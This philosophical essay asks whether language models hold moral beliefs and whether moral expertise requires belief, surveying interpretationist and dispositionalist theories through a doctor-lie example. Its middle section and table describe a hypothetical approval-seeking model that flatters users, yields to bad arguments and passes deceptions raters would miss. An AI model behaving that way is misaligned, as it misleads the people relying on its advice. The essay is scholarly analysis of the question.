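# Whether Language Models Have Moral Beliefs, and Whether Moral Expertise Needs Them

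## A model that answers moral questions well, and what it would take for it to believe its answers

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large amount of human writing, then train it further to hold a conversation and answer questions. People ask it moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague, how much a grown child owes an ailing parent, or whether a doctor may keep bad news from a patient. It usually gives a sensible answer. Whether it also believes that answer is a question for the philosophy of mind, which has several rival theories of belief. It is also a question for epistemology, the study of knowledge, because most epistemologists think that knowing something requires believing it.

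Language models could already give good moral answers several generations ago. Scientific American reported on a working paper in which evaluators found no significant difference in value between advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 and advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes an ethics column for the New York Times. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) tested newer models on 100 cases from MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which philosophers had written rubrics listing the points a good analysis should cover. They had the models write their own rubrics and measured how much of the philosophers' content these included. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89.0%, GPT-5.4 88.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.6%. The three models scored only 68 to 72% in free-form answers to the same cases, a gap that Zhu and Lazar attribute largely to how the benchmark elicits and scores answers.

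However, LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered 86.2%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test therefore probably measures how many moral considerations a model can list more than how well it weighs them, and Zhu and Lazar treat weighing as the more advanced ability.

A *consistent moral answerer* is a language model that gives stable and mostly sensible verdicts on moral questions. The label is partly an idealisation, since changes in wording that should make no difference can still change a model's answer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a further doubt from Haas and colleagues. They distinguish good performance from competence, the underlying knowledge that ought to produce it, and point out that a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints without having a stable one. Meanwhile, people act on the answers. Landes, Francis and Everett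 found that people defer to models' moral advice, though with some caution (*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*), and people ordinarily reserve deference for those who know better.

### The diagnosis example

A doctor who dreads telling a patient that she is terminally ill tells her that her scan looks fine. The patient is competent, meaning that she can understand her situation and make her own decisions. A user asks a language model whether the doctor's lie was wrong. The model's answer is that it was, because the patient needed the truth to decide about treatment and how to spend the time she has left, and the doctor's discomfort does not excuse the lie. This answer is a *verdict*, an output that classes an act as right, wrong, permissible or blameworthy, regardless of what produced it.

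Someone who believed the verdict could do more than repeat it. Three follow-up questions test for that:

- **The waiver.** Months ago the patient told the doctor that she did not want to hear a prognosis, and the doctor now keeps silent. Was that wrong too? A believer should notice that silence at the patient's own request differs from a lie for the doctor's comfort.
- **The half-truth.** The doctor avoids any false statement and remarks that many people live with this illness for years, knowing that this patient will not. A believer should see that the objection to the lie carries over.
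- **The letter.** The doctor asks the model, now working as an office assistant, to write to the patient that her results are clear. Does it write the letter?

People who agree about the lie can disagree about these details, particularly how much a waiver covers. The test is whether the model's later answers and conduct are consistent with its first verdict.

### The puzzle

The trouble with calling such a model a moral expert comes out in a short argument:

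1. An expert in a subject knows a good deal about it.
2. Nobody knows something without believing it.
3. A language model believes nothing.
4. So a language model is not an expert in anything, morality included.

The first premise is close to a definition. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, sets aside violinists and billiards players, whose expertise is a skill, and describes intellectual experts as people who know more than others in some domain and can work out answers to new questions in it. He states his more exact definition in terms of belief. An expert has more true beliefs about the domain, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people, has a substantial body of truths by any standard, and can use it to form true beliefs about new questions.

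On the second premise, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) describes the belief condition as only slightly more controversial than the condition that what one knows must be true. Colin Radford challenged it in 1966 with a story about a history quiz. Albert gives 1603 as the year of Queen Elizabeth's death. He thinks he is guessing, but he gets most such questions right because he once learned the dates and has not forgotten them. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date but does not believe it. Opponents reply that Albert believes it tacitly, or that his answer is too hesitant to express knowledge. Someone who wants to credit a model with knowledge but not belief could cite this story, though Albert has beliefs about nearly everything else, and it is doubtful whether a model does.

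The third premise is the default sceptical view, which Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. On this view, crediting a language model with beliefs is a category error that comes from seeing human traits in machines.

One could accept the conclusion, since a medical textbook also contains many truths and nobody calls it an expert. But the comparison doesn't settle the matter, because anyone can ask the model the half-truth question and get a fresh answer, which a textbook can't give.

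One way to resist the argument is to reject premise 3 and argue that the model does have beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues this about language agents, systems with a language model at their core, because almost every theory of belief it considers would allow them beliefs. The other way is to deny that expertise needs belief, which requires a different account of what makes someone an expert. Siding with Radford about premise 2 isn't enough, because Goldman's exact definition already includes belief.

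Moral knowledge can be, roughly, justified true moral belief only if moral claims can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* explicitly assumes that they can, but non-cognitivists reject this. If the non-cognitivists are right, the argument needs restating for human moral experts as well as for models.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple units in which every connection has a number, its *weight*. Training consists of adjusting the weights. In pretraining, the network works through text that often runs to trillions of words, and an algorithm changes the weights little by little so that the network better predicts the next *token*, a word or a piece of a word. In symbols, the network computes

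P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it. Pretraining yields a system that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. It might continue the diagnosis question with a second exam question. Posttraining turns it into an assistant: developers train the network further on sample conversations, and then on human rankings of its answers, so that it favours helpful, honest and harmless ones. When people use the finished model, its weights ordinarily stay fixed.

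The network's input varies with the *prompt*, which is the text a user supplies, and with the rest of the *context*, which is everything the network processes when it computes the next token. The context includes the earlier conversation, any documents, and usually a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the company running the service places before the conversation. A system prompt might set the model up as a hospital's assistant or as a cynical old surgeon. The resulting person-like speaker is the *character*, as distinct from the model that produces it, and a question about what "the model" believes may concern either. In the abstract of a Simons Foundation talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that people are talking to a virtual entity that belongs to one conversation's thread of memory, rather than to an abstract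 model or a piece of hardware.

The answer also depends on chance, because the network outputs only probabilities for the next token. A program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A setting called the temperature controls how often the program picks a token other than the most likely one. The same weights and context can therefore give different answers to the diagnosis question, and a transcript records only one run.

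Many systems now act as well as answer questions. Here, an *agent* is a language model that a program connects to tools such as a search engine, a patient database or an email account. The model outputs a command, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's context for the next step. An agent either sends the letter or doesn't, rather than only answering a hypothetical question about it.

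None of this shows that the model has no beliefs. Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, which is inferring from "developers pretrain these models to predict tokens" that "predicting tokens is all they do". Anyone who infers this ignores posttraining and confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. Avoiding the fallacy still leaves open whether the model has beliefs.

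### Belief, desire, knowledge and verdict

Philosophers use "believe" to mean taking something to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) stresses how ordinary this is. People believe that they have heads, for example, even when they aren't thinking about it. A belief is an attitude to a *proposition*, which is what a sentence expresses and can be true or false. An English and a German sentence with the same meaning express the same proposition. In the diagnosis example, the proposition is that it is wrong for a doctor to lie to a competent patient about a terminal diagnosis to avoid a hard conversation. One person may believe this, another may doubt it, and a third may hope that it is false.

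A belief typically guides speech, inference and action. Suppose a nurse believes that the doctor's lie was wrong. If someone asks her opinion and she has no reason to hide it, she will say so. If she sees that the half-truth deceives the patient for the same selfish reason, she will conclude that it was wrong too. And if she wants to avoid taking part in a wrong, she will not write the letter. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, add that most theorists expect beliefs to respond, more or less, to evidence. The nurse also keeps her belief when she is asleep. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that in a neural network, standing attitudes like this one would be in the weights, and active judgments in the activations, the temporary values computed as the network runs.

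A belief ought to match how things are and is mistaken if it doesn't, whereas a desire can go unsatisfied without anyone having made a mistake. If a doctor lies to a patient, the nurse's desire that doctors tell the truth goes unsatisfied, but she has made no error, and her belief that such lies are wrong is unaffected. Beliefs and desires produce action together, so it can be hard to tell from conduct alone which ones an agent has. An agent that declines to write the letter might represent the lie as wrong and have the goal of avoiding wrongs, or it might have the goal of avoiding complaints. Chalmers makes the general point with the example of a war or an earthquake, where it matters a great deal whether an AI system believes that the disaster has happened or has it as a goal.

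Knowledge requires more than belief. On the traditional analysis, a person knows something when it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. Belief here means outright belief, which requires having settled the matter rather than being fairly confident. Nearly all epistemologists now think these three conditions are not enough, since someone can meet them by luck. So a system could have moral beliefs and still know nothing about morality, because its beliefs were false or unsupported.

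Giving a verdict requires less than believing it, since an actor who plays an upright physician can deliver the line about the doctor's lie without believing it. Machine-learning researchers sometimes use "belief" for something closer to giving a verdict. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, a 2023 survey of models by Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, estimated how probable each choice was when a model faced a moral scenario, and how consistent the choices were. These estimates describe a tendency to produce certain verdicts. A believer would normally have that tendency too, and would also draw inferences from the belief and act on it.

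Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's answers do not even have literal meaning. In their view, words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, and language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. Cappelen and Dever, whose view Millière and Buckner report, argue that people constantly and literally describe models as answering questions, and that answering presupposes beliefs and intentions, so whatever justifies the description also justifies ascribing beliefs to models. Both arguments depend heavily on a premise that opponents will reject. A defender of machine belief will not concede that models lack intentions, and a sceptic will say that "answering" is a loose way of talking, as when a driver says that the satnav thinks the road is closed.

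### Three theories of belief

*Interpretationism* is the view that a system has a belief if the best interpretation of its behaviour includes that belief. Its two most prominent defenders, Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system's inner workings matter only through the behaviour they produce.

*Dispositionalism* is the view that believing something means being disposed to act, reason and perhaps feel in the ways typical of believing it. On this view, believing that the doctor's lie is wrong is rather like being an extravert. Both are lasting patterns of dispositions that need not come from any one item in the head.

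*Representationalism* is the view that believing something means having an internal state that represents it and plays the causal role of a belief. On this view, flawless answers about the diagnosis would be evidence of such a state, but a system that gave them without having that state would not believe them.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that no theory of belief is universally accepted. The choice of theory affects what an experiment can show. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that attributing beliefs to models can help predict what they do, but grants that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. A representationalist can easily take this position, but it is much harder for an interpretationist, who thinks having a belief is mostly a matter of whether attributing it successfully predicts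 behaviour.

Consciousness matters here only if a theory of belief requires it. None of the three theories does as stated above, but some versions do. In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel defends a version of dispositionalism that counts felt surprise, felt confidence and inner speech among the marks of believing. On this view, a system with no experience could be at best an in-between case. For systems whose consciousness is in doubt, he proposes a second term, *belief\**, which covers the behavioural and cognitive side of belief but not experience.

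## Interpretationism: belief as the best explanation of what the system does

Interpretationists hold that the model believes the doctor's lie was wrong if the best explanation of its behaviour includes that belief, and that there is no further question about whether it really believes this.

On this view, whether a system has beliefs depends on what makes an explanation the best one. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, judge an explanation by its accuracy, its power, and how easy its predictions are to derive. An explanation has power if it makes predictions in many circumstances that one can specify independently. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground has almost no power, since nobody can say in advance when an apple will want that. Saying that a friend buys coffee because she wants some and believes that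 the café sells it works much better. Atomic physics would be more accurate, but nobody could use it to predict when she will want coffee.

Beliefs don't have to explain everything a system does. People have beliefs even though beliefs don't explain why they shiver or make slips of the tongue. A false answer can also express a belief. Suppose a user tells a model that someone called Lu is a professor of French history, and the model adds, without evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard. Lederman and Mahowald point out that ascribing this false belief to the model helps predict that it will say Lu's office is in Cambridge.

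### How to interpret a stranger

In his 1981 essay "True Believers", Daniel Dennett described a method for predicting what a system will do. We treat the system as a rational agent and work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose. We then predict that it will do whatever would serve those desires if those beliefs were true. Dennett called this the *intentional stance*. He contrasted it with the physical stance, in which we predict from a thing's material make-up, and the design stance, in which we predict from what its makers built it to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the hour we set.

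All three stances apply to a language model. From the physical stance, we would have to follow the electronics through billions of multiplications. From the design stance, we would say that the model produces likely text of a kind that human raters approved. From the intentional stance, we would say that the model thinks it wrong to deceive a patient for one's own comfort, and predict that it will therefore object to a half-truth as well as a lie.

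In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argued that success of this kind shows that beliefs are more than a convenience. Keeling and Street (2026) explain in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that, by his test, data contain a pattern if they can be described more efficiently than by recording every detail. His example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A shape called a glider moves across the grid, and anyone who has spotted it can predict where it will go without calculating each cell. Dennett thought that beliefs are real in the same way as gliders.

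Donald Davidson started from speech. He imagined an interpreter who has no dictionary and can observe only which sentences a speaker holds true, and when. What a speaker holds true depends both on what her words mean and on what she believes, so the interpreter must hold one fixed to discover the other. Davidson's solution was the *principle of charity*, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. If she says "es regnet" whenever it rains, the interpreter should conclude that she believes it is raining, not that she is saying the sun is out and getting it wrong every time.

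In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis gave the interpreter more evidence. She knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what he believes, wants and means. Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of his behaviour, and his words should normally express his beliefs. Lewis also changed the principle of charity so that the interpreter ascribes the beliefs and desires she would have had with Karl's evidence and training. This allows for the mistakes that anyone in Karl's position would make. The change matters for language models because their training is very unlike anyone's upbringing.

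### Why beliefs and desires come as a pair

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) use two definitions from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. Each definition refers to the other state, so an interpreter has to work out beliefs and desires together. Conversation also involves both states. As Frankish (2024) puts it in *What are large language models doing*, we ask a question because we want to know something and believe that the hearer may know the answer.

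A little decision theory shows how serious the problem is. Suppose an agent always picks the action *a* with the highest expected value:

EV(a) = Σₛ P(s) × U(a, s)

Here P(s) is how probable the agent takes situation *s* to be, and U(a, s) is how much it values the result of doing *a* in that situation. Now replace P with different probabilities P′, ruling out no situation that P allowed, and adjust the values to compensate:

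U′(a, s) = U(a, s) × P(s) / P′(s)

Every expected value stays the same, so an agent with the new beliefs and values makes exactly the same choices.

For example, suppose a model must answer "wrong" or "not wrong" about the doctor's lie. One interpreter says the model is 90% confident that the lie was wrong and values any correct answer at 1. The expected values are then 0.9 for "wrong" and 0.1 for "not wrong". Another interpreter says the model is 50% confident that the lie was wrong, but values a correct "wrong" at 1.8 and a correct "not wrong" at 0.2. This gives the same expected values. So the same answer could come from a model with a firm moral opinion or from a model with no opinion and a strong preference for erring on the side of blame.

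An interpreter can learn more about what a system believes by changing the stakes and seeing what it does. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder did this with 500 cases from each of three tasks: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They gave each model 16 prompts about every case. Some prompts asked for a probability. Others asked for a decision and stated either how bad each kind of error would be or the odds on a bet. From some of the answers, they inferred a single number for the model's degree of belief about each case, then used it to predict the other answers.

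For the most capable models, the predictions put the answers in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, and weaker models did much worse. For an interpretationist, that is good evidence that strong models have beliefs about kidneys and werewolves. But all three areas have answers that someone can eventually check, and none of the questions was moral.

### Two explanations of one verdict

Two explanations could account for the model's verdict on the doctor. On the *belief explanation*, the model believes that the lie was wrong and aims to give true answers. On the *approval explanation*, it has no view about the lie and aims to say whatever earns reward. The table lists what each explanation would predict if the raters had rewarded sensible answers during training and had also tended to reward agreement with the user.

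| Prompt | Belief explanation | Approval explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Was the doctor's lie wrong? | Yes | Yes |
| Was the half-truth wrong too? | Yes, it also deceives her | Yes, it also deceives her |
| What if the patient had asked not to know? | Silence at her request is different | Silence at her request is different |
| The user is the doctor, exhausted, and wants to hear that she did nothing wrong | Kind, but says that the lie was wrong | Reassures her |
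| The user gives a bad argument for the lie and clearly likes it | Holds to the verdict | Comes round |
| The user says that an examiner accepts only "permissible", then asks for the model's own view | "Wrong" | "Permissible" |
| The doctor misleads with a true statistic, and most raters would miss the trick | Points out the deception | Passes it |

We can tell the two explanations apart only with a prompt for which the true answer differs from the rewarded one. On ordinary moral questions, including the waiver and the half-truth, the two answers are the same, so a hundred more sensible responses from the model would not help.

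The approval explanation's predictions depend on what the raters rewarded, though. If they had punished flattery, it would predict that the model stands firm with the exhausted doctor. Its defender can therefore accommodate any awkward result by adding that the raters must have rewarded that too, but then it explains no more than saying that an apple falls because it wants to. To avoid this, an interpreter has to find out what the training rewarded before looking at the model's answers. Developers could often do this because they have the raters' instructions and ratings, but outsiders usually can't.

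If the raters had rewarded true answers in every possible case, no output could show whether the model believes its answers or only gives them to win approval. To predict an answer from the approval explanation, one would first have to work out which answer is true and then assume that the model gives it for the reward. This assumption adds no new predictions, so an interpretationist should drop it and credit the model with the belief.

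The approval explanation still ascribes a desire to the model, along with beliefs about what raters like. If it is correct, the model has beliefs but no moral belief about the doctor. Goldstein and Levinstein take this possibility seriously, and suggest that a stable goal such as pleasing the user might explain answers that vary from one conversation to the next. Avoiding beliefs altogether requires a design-stance version of the explanation. Shanahan (2022) gives one in *Talking About Large Language Models*, where he says that questioning a model trained on human ratings is really asking which likely words users and raters would most approve of. The post *Tools, agents, and sycophantic things* recommends switching between such stances as the problem requires, and treats "tool", "agent" and "sycophant" as prototypes for making predictions.

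### Charity about values

Davidson extended charity from facts to values. In "Mental Events" (1970) he wrote that an interpreter should try to find a person "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", again by the interpreter's own standards. He defended the idea at more length in later essays, including "Expressing Evaluations" (1984). Suppose a stranger applied a word to kindness, honesty and keeping promises, and never to cruelty. It would make much more sense to translate the word as "good" than to translate it as "wrong" and conclude that he has monstrous values. Two people can disagree about whether a particular lie was wrong, but Davidson thought that a disagreement about values is only intelligible against a background of values that both sides share.

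A language model that answers moral questions consistently does very well by this standard, but that looks suspicious because developers trained it to give answers that people like. If an interpreter looks for agreement with us, a model trained to give answers we agree with will pass regardless of what produces those answers.

The worry partly misunderstands the principle of charity. An interpreter uses Davidson's principle to decide which beliefs and values to ascribe to a creature that has some. It was never meant to test whether a thing has any. Agreement can establish that the model's word "wrong" is best translated as our word "wrong" without establishing whether the model aims at truth or at approval.

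Lewis's version is less favorable to the view that the model has moral beliefs. His interpreter imagines having had the same evidence and training as the model. Someone who had read most of what people have written about right and wrong would probably have moral opinions. But if a rater had then marked every answer they gave, they might well have come to care about the marks. So Lewis's principle gives some support both to the explanation that the model has moral beliefs and to the explanation that it is after high marks.

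Children also learn morality partly through approval, and nobody concludes that adults have no moral beliefs, so the history of a model's training can't by itself show that the model has none. But adults whose parents taught them that white lies are fine sometimes decide that they aren't, and can explain why. When developers have trained a model to agree, its agreement is usually weak evidence of what it believes. Cases where it departs from what its raters wanted, for reasons they could come to accept, are stronger evidence.

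### Names that nobody had used before

Lederman and Mahowald approach belief through the meaning of words. They begin by defending the view that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a photocopier, and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. A photocopy of the word "Shakespeare" refers to Shakespeare because whoever wrote the original page was referring to him. They argue that a model's sentences can similarly inherit meaning from human writing, even when nobody has written those exact sentences.

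New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald told GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts under the new name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a pamphlet, joined the Committee of Public Safety during the Reign of Terror, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from human text, because nobody had called him that. They also describe a model that draws a picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, which didn't exist until the model drew them.

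On a standard theory, introducing a name takes an intention to use it for a particular thing. If the model has intentions, they can explain how the names it introduces refer. If it doesn't, the reference has to come from a human, and Lederman and Mahowald object to each candidate. They argue that it can't come from the raters, because models that no human has rated could probably do the task too, and that it can't come from the user, because a random generator might produce the same prompt by chance. They find the reader the most promising candidate, but doubt that a sound has meaning just because a reader can learn from it. People could learn about the weather from a frog whose croak sounded like "rain" and reliably came before wet weather, but the frog wouldn't be speaking English.

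Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who hold that models lack the intentions that meaning requires, can reply that "Marion Starlight" refers to nobody. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for this answer, although it denies meaning to an apparently meaningful name. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* instead traces the reference to the intentions behind the system's design. Lederman and Mahowald object that two teams might build the same model, one as a chatbot and one to measure how probable sentences are, and that it would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred. I don't think this objection is decisive, because a defender of design intentions could accept the odd result. What an instrument's reading means often does depend on what its makers built it for.

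Even if the argument from names succeeds, it supports only the claim that the model intends to refer to Robespierre. That counts against the blanket claim that models have no attitudes, but showing that a model has a moral belief requires a further argument.

### Agents with tools

Goldstein and Levinstein look for beliefs in what systems do. They argue that producing text can count as action, since much human action now takes place in text and a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires. Coding agents strengthen the case because they break a large task into parts, edit several files, run tests, and change their plan when a test fails. A natural explanation is that the agent has a belief about the state of the code, a desire to meet the user's specification, and an intention to follow its current plan.

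They have three reservations:

- **Borrowed goals.** The user's prompt sets the agent's objective, so the desires that an interpreter ascribes depend on explicit instructions.
- **No lasting memory.** Each session starts from a blank slate, so the agent builds up no stable set of beliefs over time.
- **Shallow values.** Goldstein and Levinstein cite an argument by Millière that current training produces tendencies that shift with the prompt, and no genuine deliberation about norms.

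The borrowed goals should not trouble an interpretationist much. An employee's tasks come from her employer, but her beliefs still explain how she carries them out. The lack of memory matters more for beliefs about a particular project than for moral beliefs, which a model could keep in its weights between sessions. The shallowness of the values is the serious problem, because it concerns moral attitudes directly. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the question remains open.

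Suppose the hospital's agent, told to write that the patient's results are clear, opens her record, finds the terminal diagnosis and declines. It is hard to explain this without a belief about what the record contains. A moral belief would explain the rest, but so would a rule against sending letters that contradict the record. Agents therefore provide better evidence for factual beliefs than for moral ones. (Agents that condemn the lie and then write the letter raise a separate problem, about what moral belief requires.)

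### From useful to real

Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires, by definition, if we can predict it well from the intentional stance. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks this makes the matter depend too much on the observer. He treats explanatory success as evidence of agency, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but is not the ability itself. The evidence is especially strong if the intentional stance is indispensable, so that lower-level descriptions fail to capture what the system can do. Physicists believe in gravity for the same sort of reason, because their explanations need it.

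List also answers the charge that a model is a "stochastic parrot", which merely produces text that fits its input statistically. Following Levinstein and Herrmann, he argues that a system trained only to reduce its prediction errors could still develop internal states that work as beliefs, because representing the world accurately helps with prediction. If the belief and approval explanations of the doctor case fit every output equally well, Dennett would see no further question about which is true, but List, as a realist, can hold that one of them is true and look for other evidence.

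Chalmers is more cautious. He uses the interpretationist's definition of belief to define a new term, *quasi-belief*. A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted, under an appropriate scheme, as believing it. He is stipulating what the term means, not proposing a theory of belief. In the abstract of his talk for the Simons Foundation, he describes the models people interact with as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

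The term leaves open whether a quasi-belief is also a belief. An interpretationist will say that it always is, and someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness will say that it sometimes isn't. People have quasi-beliefs too, so "quasi" doesn't mean "fake". Much also depends on what counts as the "appropriate scheme" in the definition. If the belief explanation is the best one, the model quasi-believes that the doctor's lie was wrong, but if the approval explanation is the best, it has quasi-beliefs only about what people like to hear.

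### Thermostats and rival interpretations

If a system has beliefs whenever it is useful to say so, then a thermostat seems to believe that the room is too cold. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that interpretationism ascribes mental states to artificial systems too freely. Quasi-belief faces a similar complaint. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, notes that one could say that ELIZA quasi-desires to know more about its user. ELIZA was a 1960s chatbot that used simple rules to turn people's statements into questions. Congdon feels that it differs from a language model in more than degree.

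Dennett was willing to grant the thermostat beliefs of a very minimal sort. Lederman and Mahowald have a better reply, that a system has beliefs only if they are the best explanation of its behaviour. ELIZA might fool someone for an hour, but treating it as a lookup table predicts its behaviour, including its blunders, more accurately than attributing beliefs to it. So on their account ELIZA has no beliefs.

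The same reply works for a simple moral machine, such as a filter that prints "wrong" whenever a story contains a false statement to a patient. The filter correctly condemns the doctor's lie, but it passes the half-truth, which contains no false statement, and condemns an actor who says a false line to a patient in a play. "It looks for false statements" predicts all three verdicts, while "it believes that deceiving patients is wrong" predicts only the first. If a language model handles all three cases correctly, the belief explanation has no rival this simple, although the approval explanation remains possible.

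Critics also object that several interpretations may fit the same behaviour equally well. Davidson thought this harmless, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Dennett went further in "Real Patterns" and accepted that two interpreters could ascribe substantially different beliefs to one person, with no deeper fact about which was right. He also held that fewer interpretations fit a more complex system, one with many senses and many things to do. A thermostat's circuit, by contrast, could just as well control the water level in a tank, so its "belief" is barely about temperature.

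This helps the case for belief in language models only up to a point. The models produce a lot of text, and any interpretation must fit all of it. But the belief and approval explanations predict different behaviour when the true answer is not the rewarded one, so they are not equivalent in the way two temperature scales are. An interpreter should run any test that can distinguish them. If no test could, even in principle, a strict interpretationist must say that there is no fact about which is correct, and many people will take that as a reason to look inside the system.

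### Shanahan on true belief and role play

Shanahan allows that people may say a model "believes" something, just as they say a phone thinks it is in the car park, but he denies that this is literally true of a simple question-answering system. Suppose Alice asks her friend Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, then asks a chatbot, and both answer "Burundi". Bob could check a map, ask someone who knows, or argue the point. The chatbot's underlying model has nothing to check its words against. Shanahan holds that a system can have beliefs about the world only if it can update its beliefs in light of evidence from the world.

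Writing in 2022, Shanahan distinguished the bare model from the larger system around it, and granted that the intentional stance becomes more compelling for a system that consults outside sources and corrects itself. Today's coding agents do something close to this. When a test fails, the agent stops treating the code as correct and tries something else. Its weights don't change, but Goldstein and Levinstein argue that learning within a conversation is enough for a system to change its mind. So agents meet much of Shanahan's demand on factual matters.

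Tools don't fully answer Shanahan's objection, because he also stresses that people learn language in a shared world and that talk of belief rests on a common evolutionary heritage, which no tool can supply. An interpretationist will deny that this matters. Lederman and Mahowald point out that aliens with a very different internal architecture could plausibly have beliefs if they behaved much as we do.

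Moral verdicts are harder to check. An agent can check whether the patient waived her right to know, but it can't look up whether lying to her was wrong. People can't either, so they think it through and argue with each other, and Shanahan counts both among the ways of testing a claim. A model can do both too, but it has to show that it changes its verdicts in response to good arguments and not just to insistent users. The same test distinguishes belief from the pursuit of approval.

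Shanahan also proposed, with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds in 2023, that a chatbot's talk is role play. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. An honest human player thinks of an object at the start, but a model may only produce answers that fit its earlier ones, without ever choosing an object, so that rerunning the last step produces a different object. Perhaps the model likewise states the moral opinions of a decent character without holding any itself.

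One reply is that simulating some activities amounts to doing them. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) gives the example of a computer that multiplies, which is actually calculating and not merely simulating calculation. The same may be true of inferring "the half-truth was wrong" from "the half-truth deceives her". It isn't obviously true of caring about the patient, if moral belief requires that.

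Keeling and Street give a more thoroughly interpretationist reply. They consider two friends playing Dungeons and Dragons, one as a ruthless queen and the other as a bard. The players' own minds explain everything that minds for the characters would, and they also explain what happens when a player drops out of character. So there is no need to attribute further minds to the queen and the bard, even though one can predict the queen's next move from her desires. Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot's character is different, because the model behind it has no coherent psychology of its own that could explain the character's behavior instead. They make an exception for thin characters, such as a pirate who only produces a few clichés, because the prompt "You are a pirate" is enough to explain those.

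Their argument depends on there being no actor behind the assistant, a claim they base partly on what they call early evidence about how models behave outside ordinary conversation. If researchers found a stable set of goals there, we would no longer need the character's beliefs to explain the behaviour, just as we don't need the queen's. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) borrows a related distinction from Chalmers, between a model that merely plays a role and one that has realised it.

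An interpreter can look for the difference between role play and belief in the model's behaviour. A model told to play a cynical old surgeon may say that the doctor's lie was fine. If it drops the role and condemns the lie when told that a real patient is waiting for advice, the surgeon's verdict was role play, and the assistant's verdict is the better candidate for a belief. This leaves open whether the belief would belong to the model or to the assistant character, a question that comes up again when a model's answers change.

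## Dispositionalism: belief as a pattern of speech, inference, action and feeling

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle gives the example of a skater who believes the ice is dangerously thin. She says so and objects when someone denies it. She also skates warily, warns other people, imagines what could go wrong, and shudders. Ryle held that believing the ice is thin consists in being prone to do, think and feel such things. Dispositionalists have built on that idea, and would say the model believes the doctor's lie was wrong if it is disposed to speak, reason and act as a believer would.

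A disposition concerns what would happen under certain conditions. Salt in a dry cupboard is soluble because it would dissolve if put in water. A model can likewise have dispositions about the doctor's lie when nobody is asking about it.

In 1990 Ruth Marcus proposed that to believe something is to be disposed to act as if it were so, given one's desires, needs and circumstances. Stalnaker's definition is also dispositional, since it ties belief to acting in ways that would satisfy one's desires. Both views are close to interpretationism because they concern what a system would do rather than how it is built. But interpretationists ask which explanation of the behaviour is best, while dispositionalists ask only whether the system has the relevant dispositions.

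Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, made the theory broader and looser. He proposed that each belief has a *dispositional stereotype*, a cluster of dispositions that people tend to associate with it. The stereotype for believing that there is beer in the fridge includes saying so, looking there when one wants a beer, concluding that the fridge isn't empty, and feeling surprised if there is no beer in it. The list is open-ended, and no single item is necessary or sufficient. Someone has the belief if she matches the stereotype well enough, and the central dispositions count for more than the marginal ones.

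What counts as "well enough" depends on why we want to know. Schwitzgebel imagines a child who has memorised that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but has no idea whether the Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. If we want to predict how she will do in a quiz on dates, we can fairly say that she believes it. In other contexts, saying so would be misleading. A model that could recite the medical profession's rule against lying, but couldn't tell which of several doctors had broken it, would be in much the same position.

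### Narrow and wide dispositionalism

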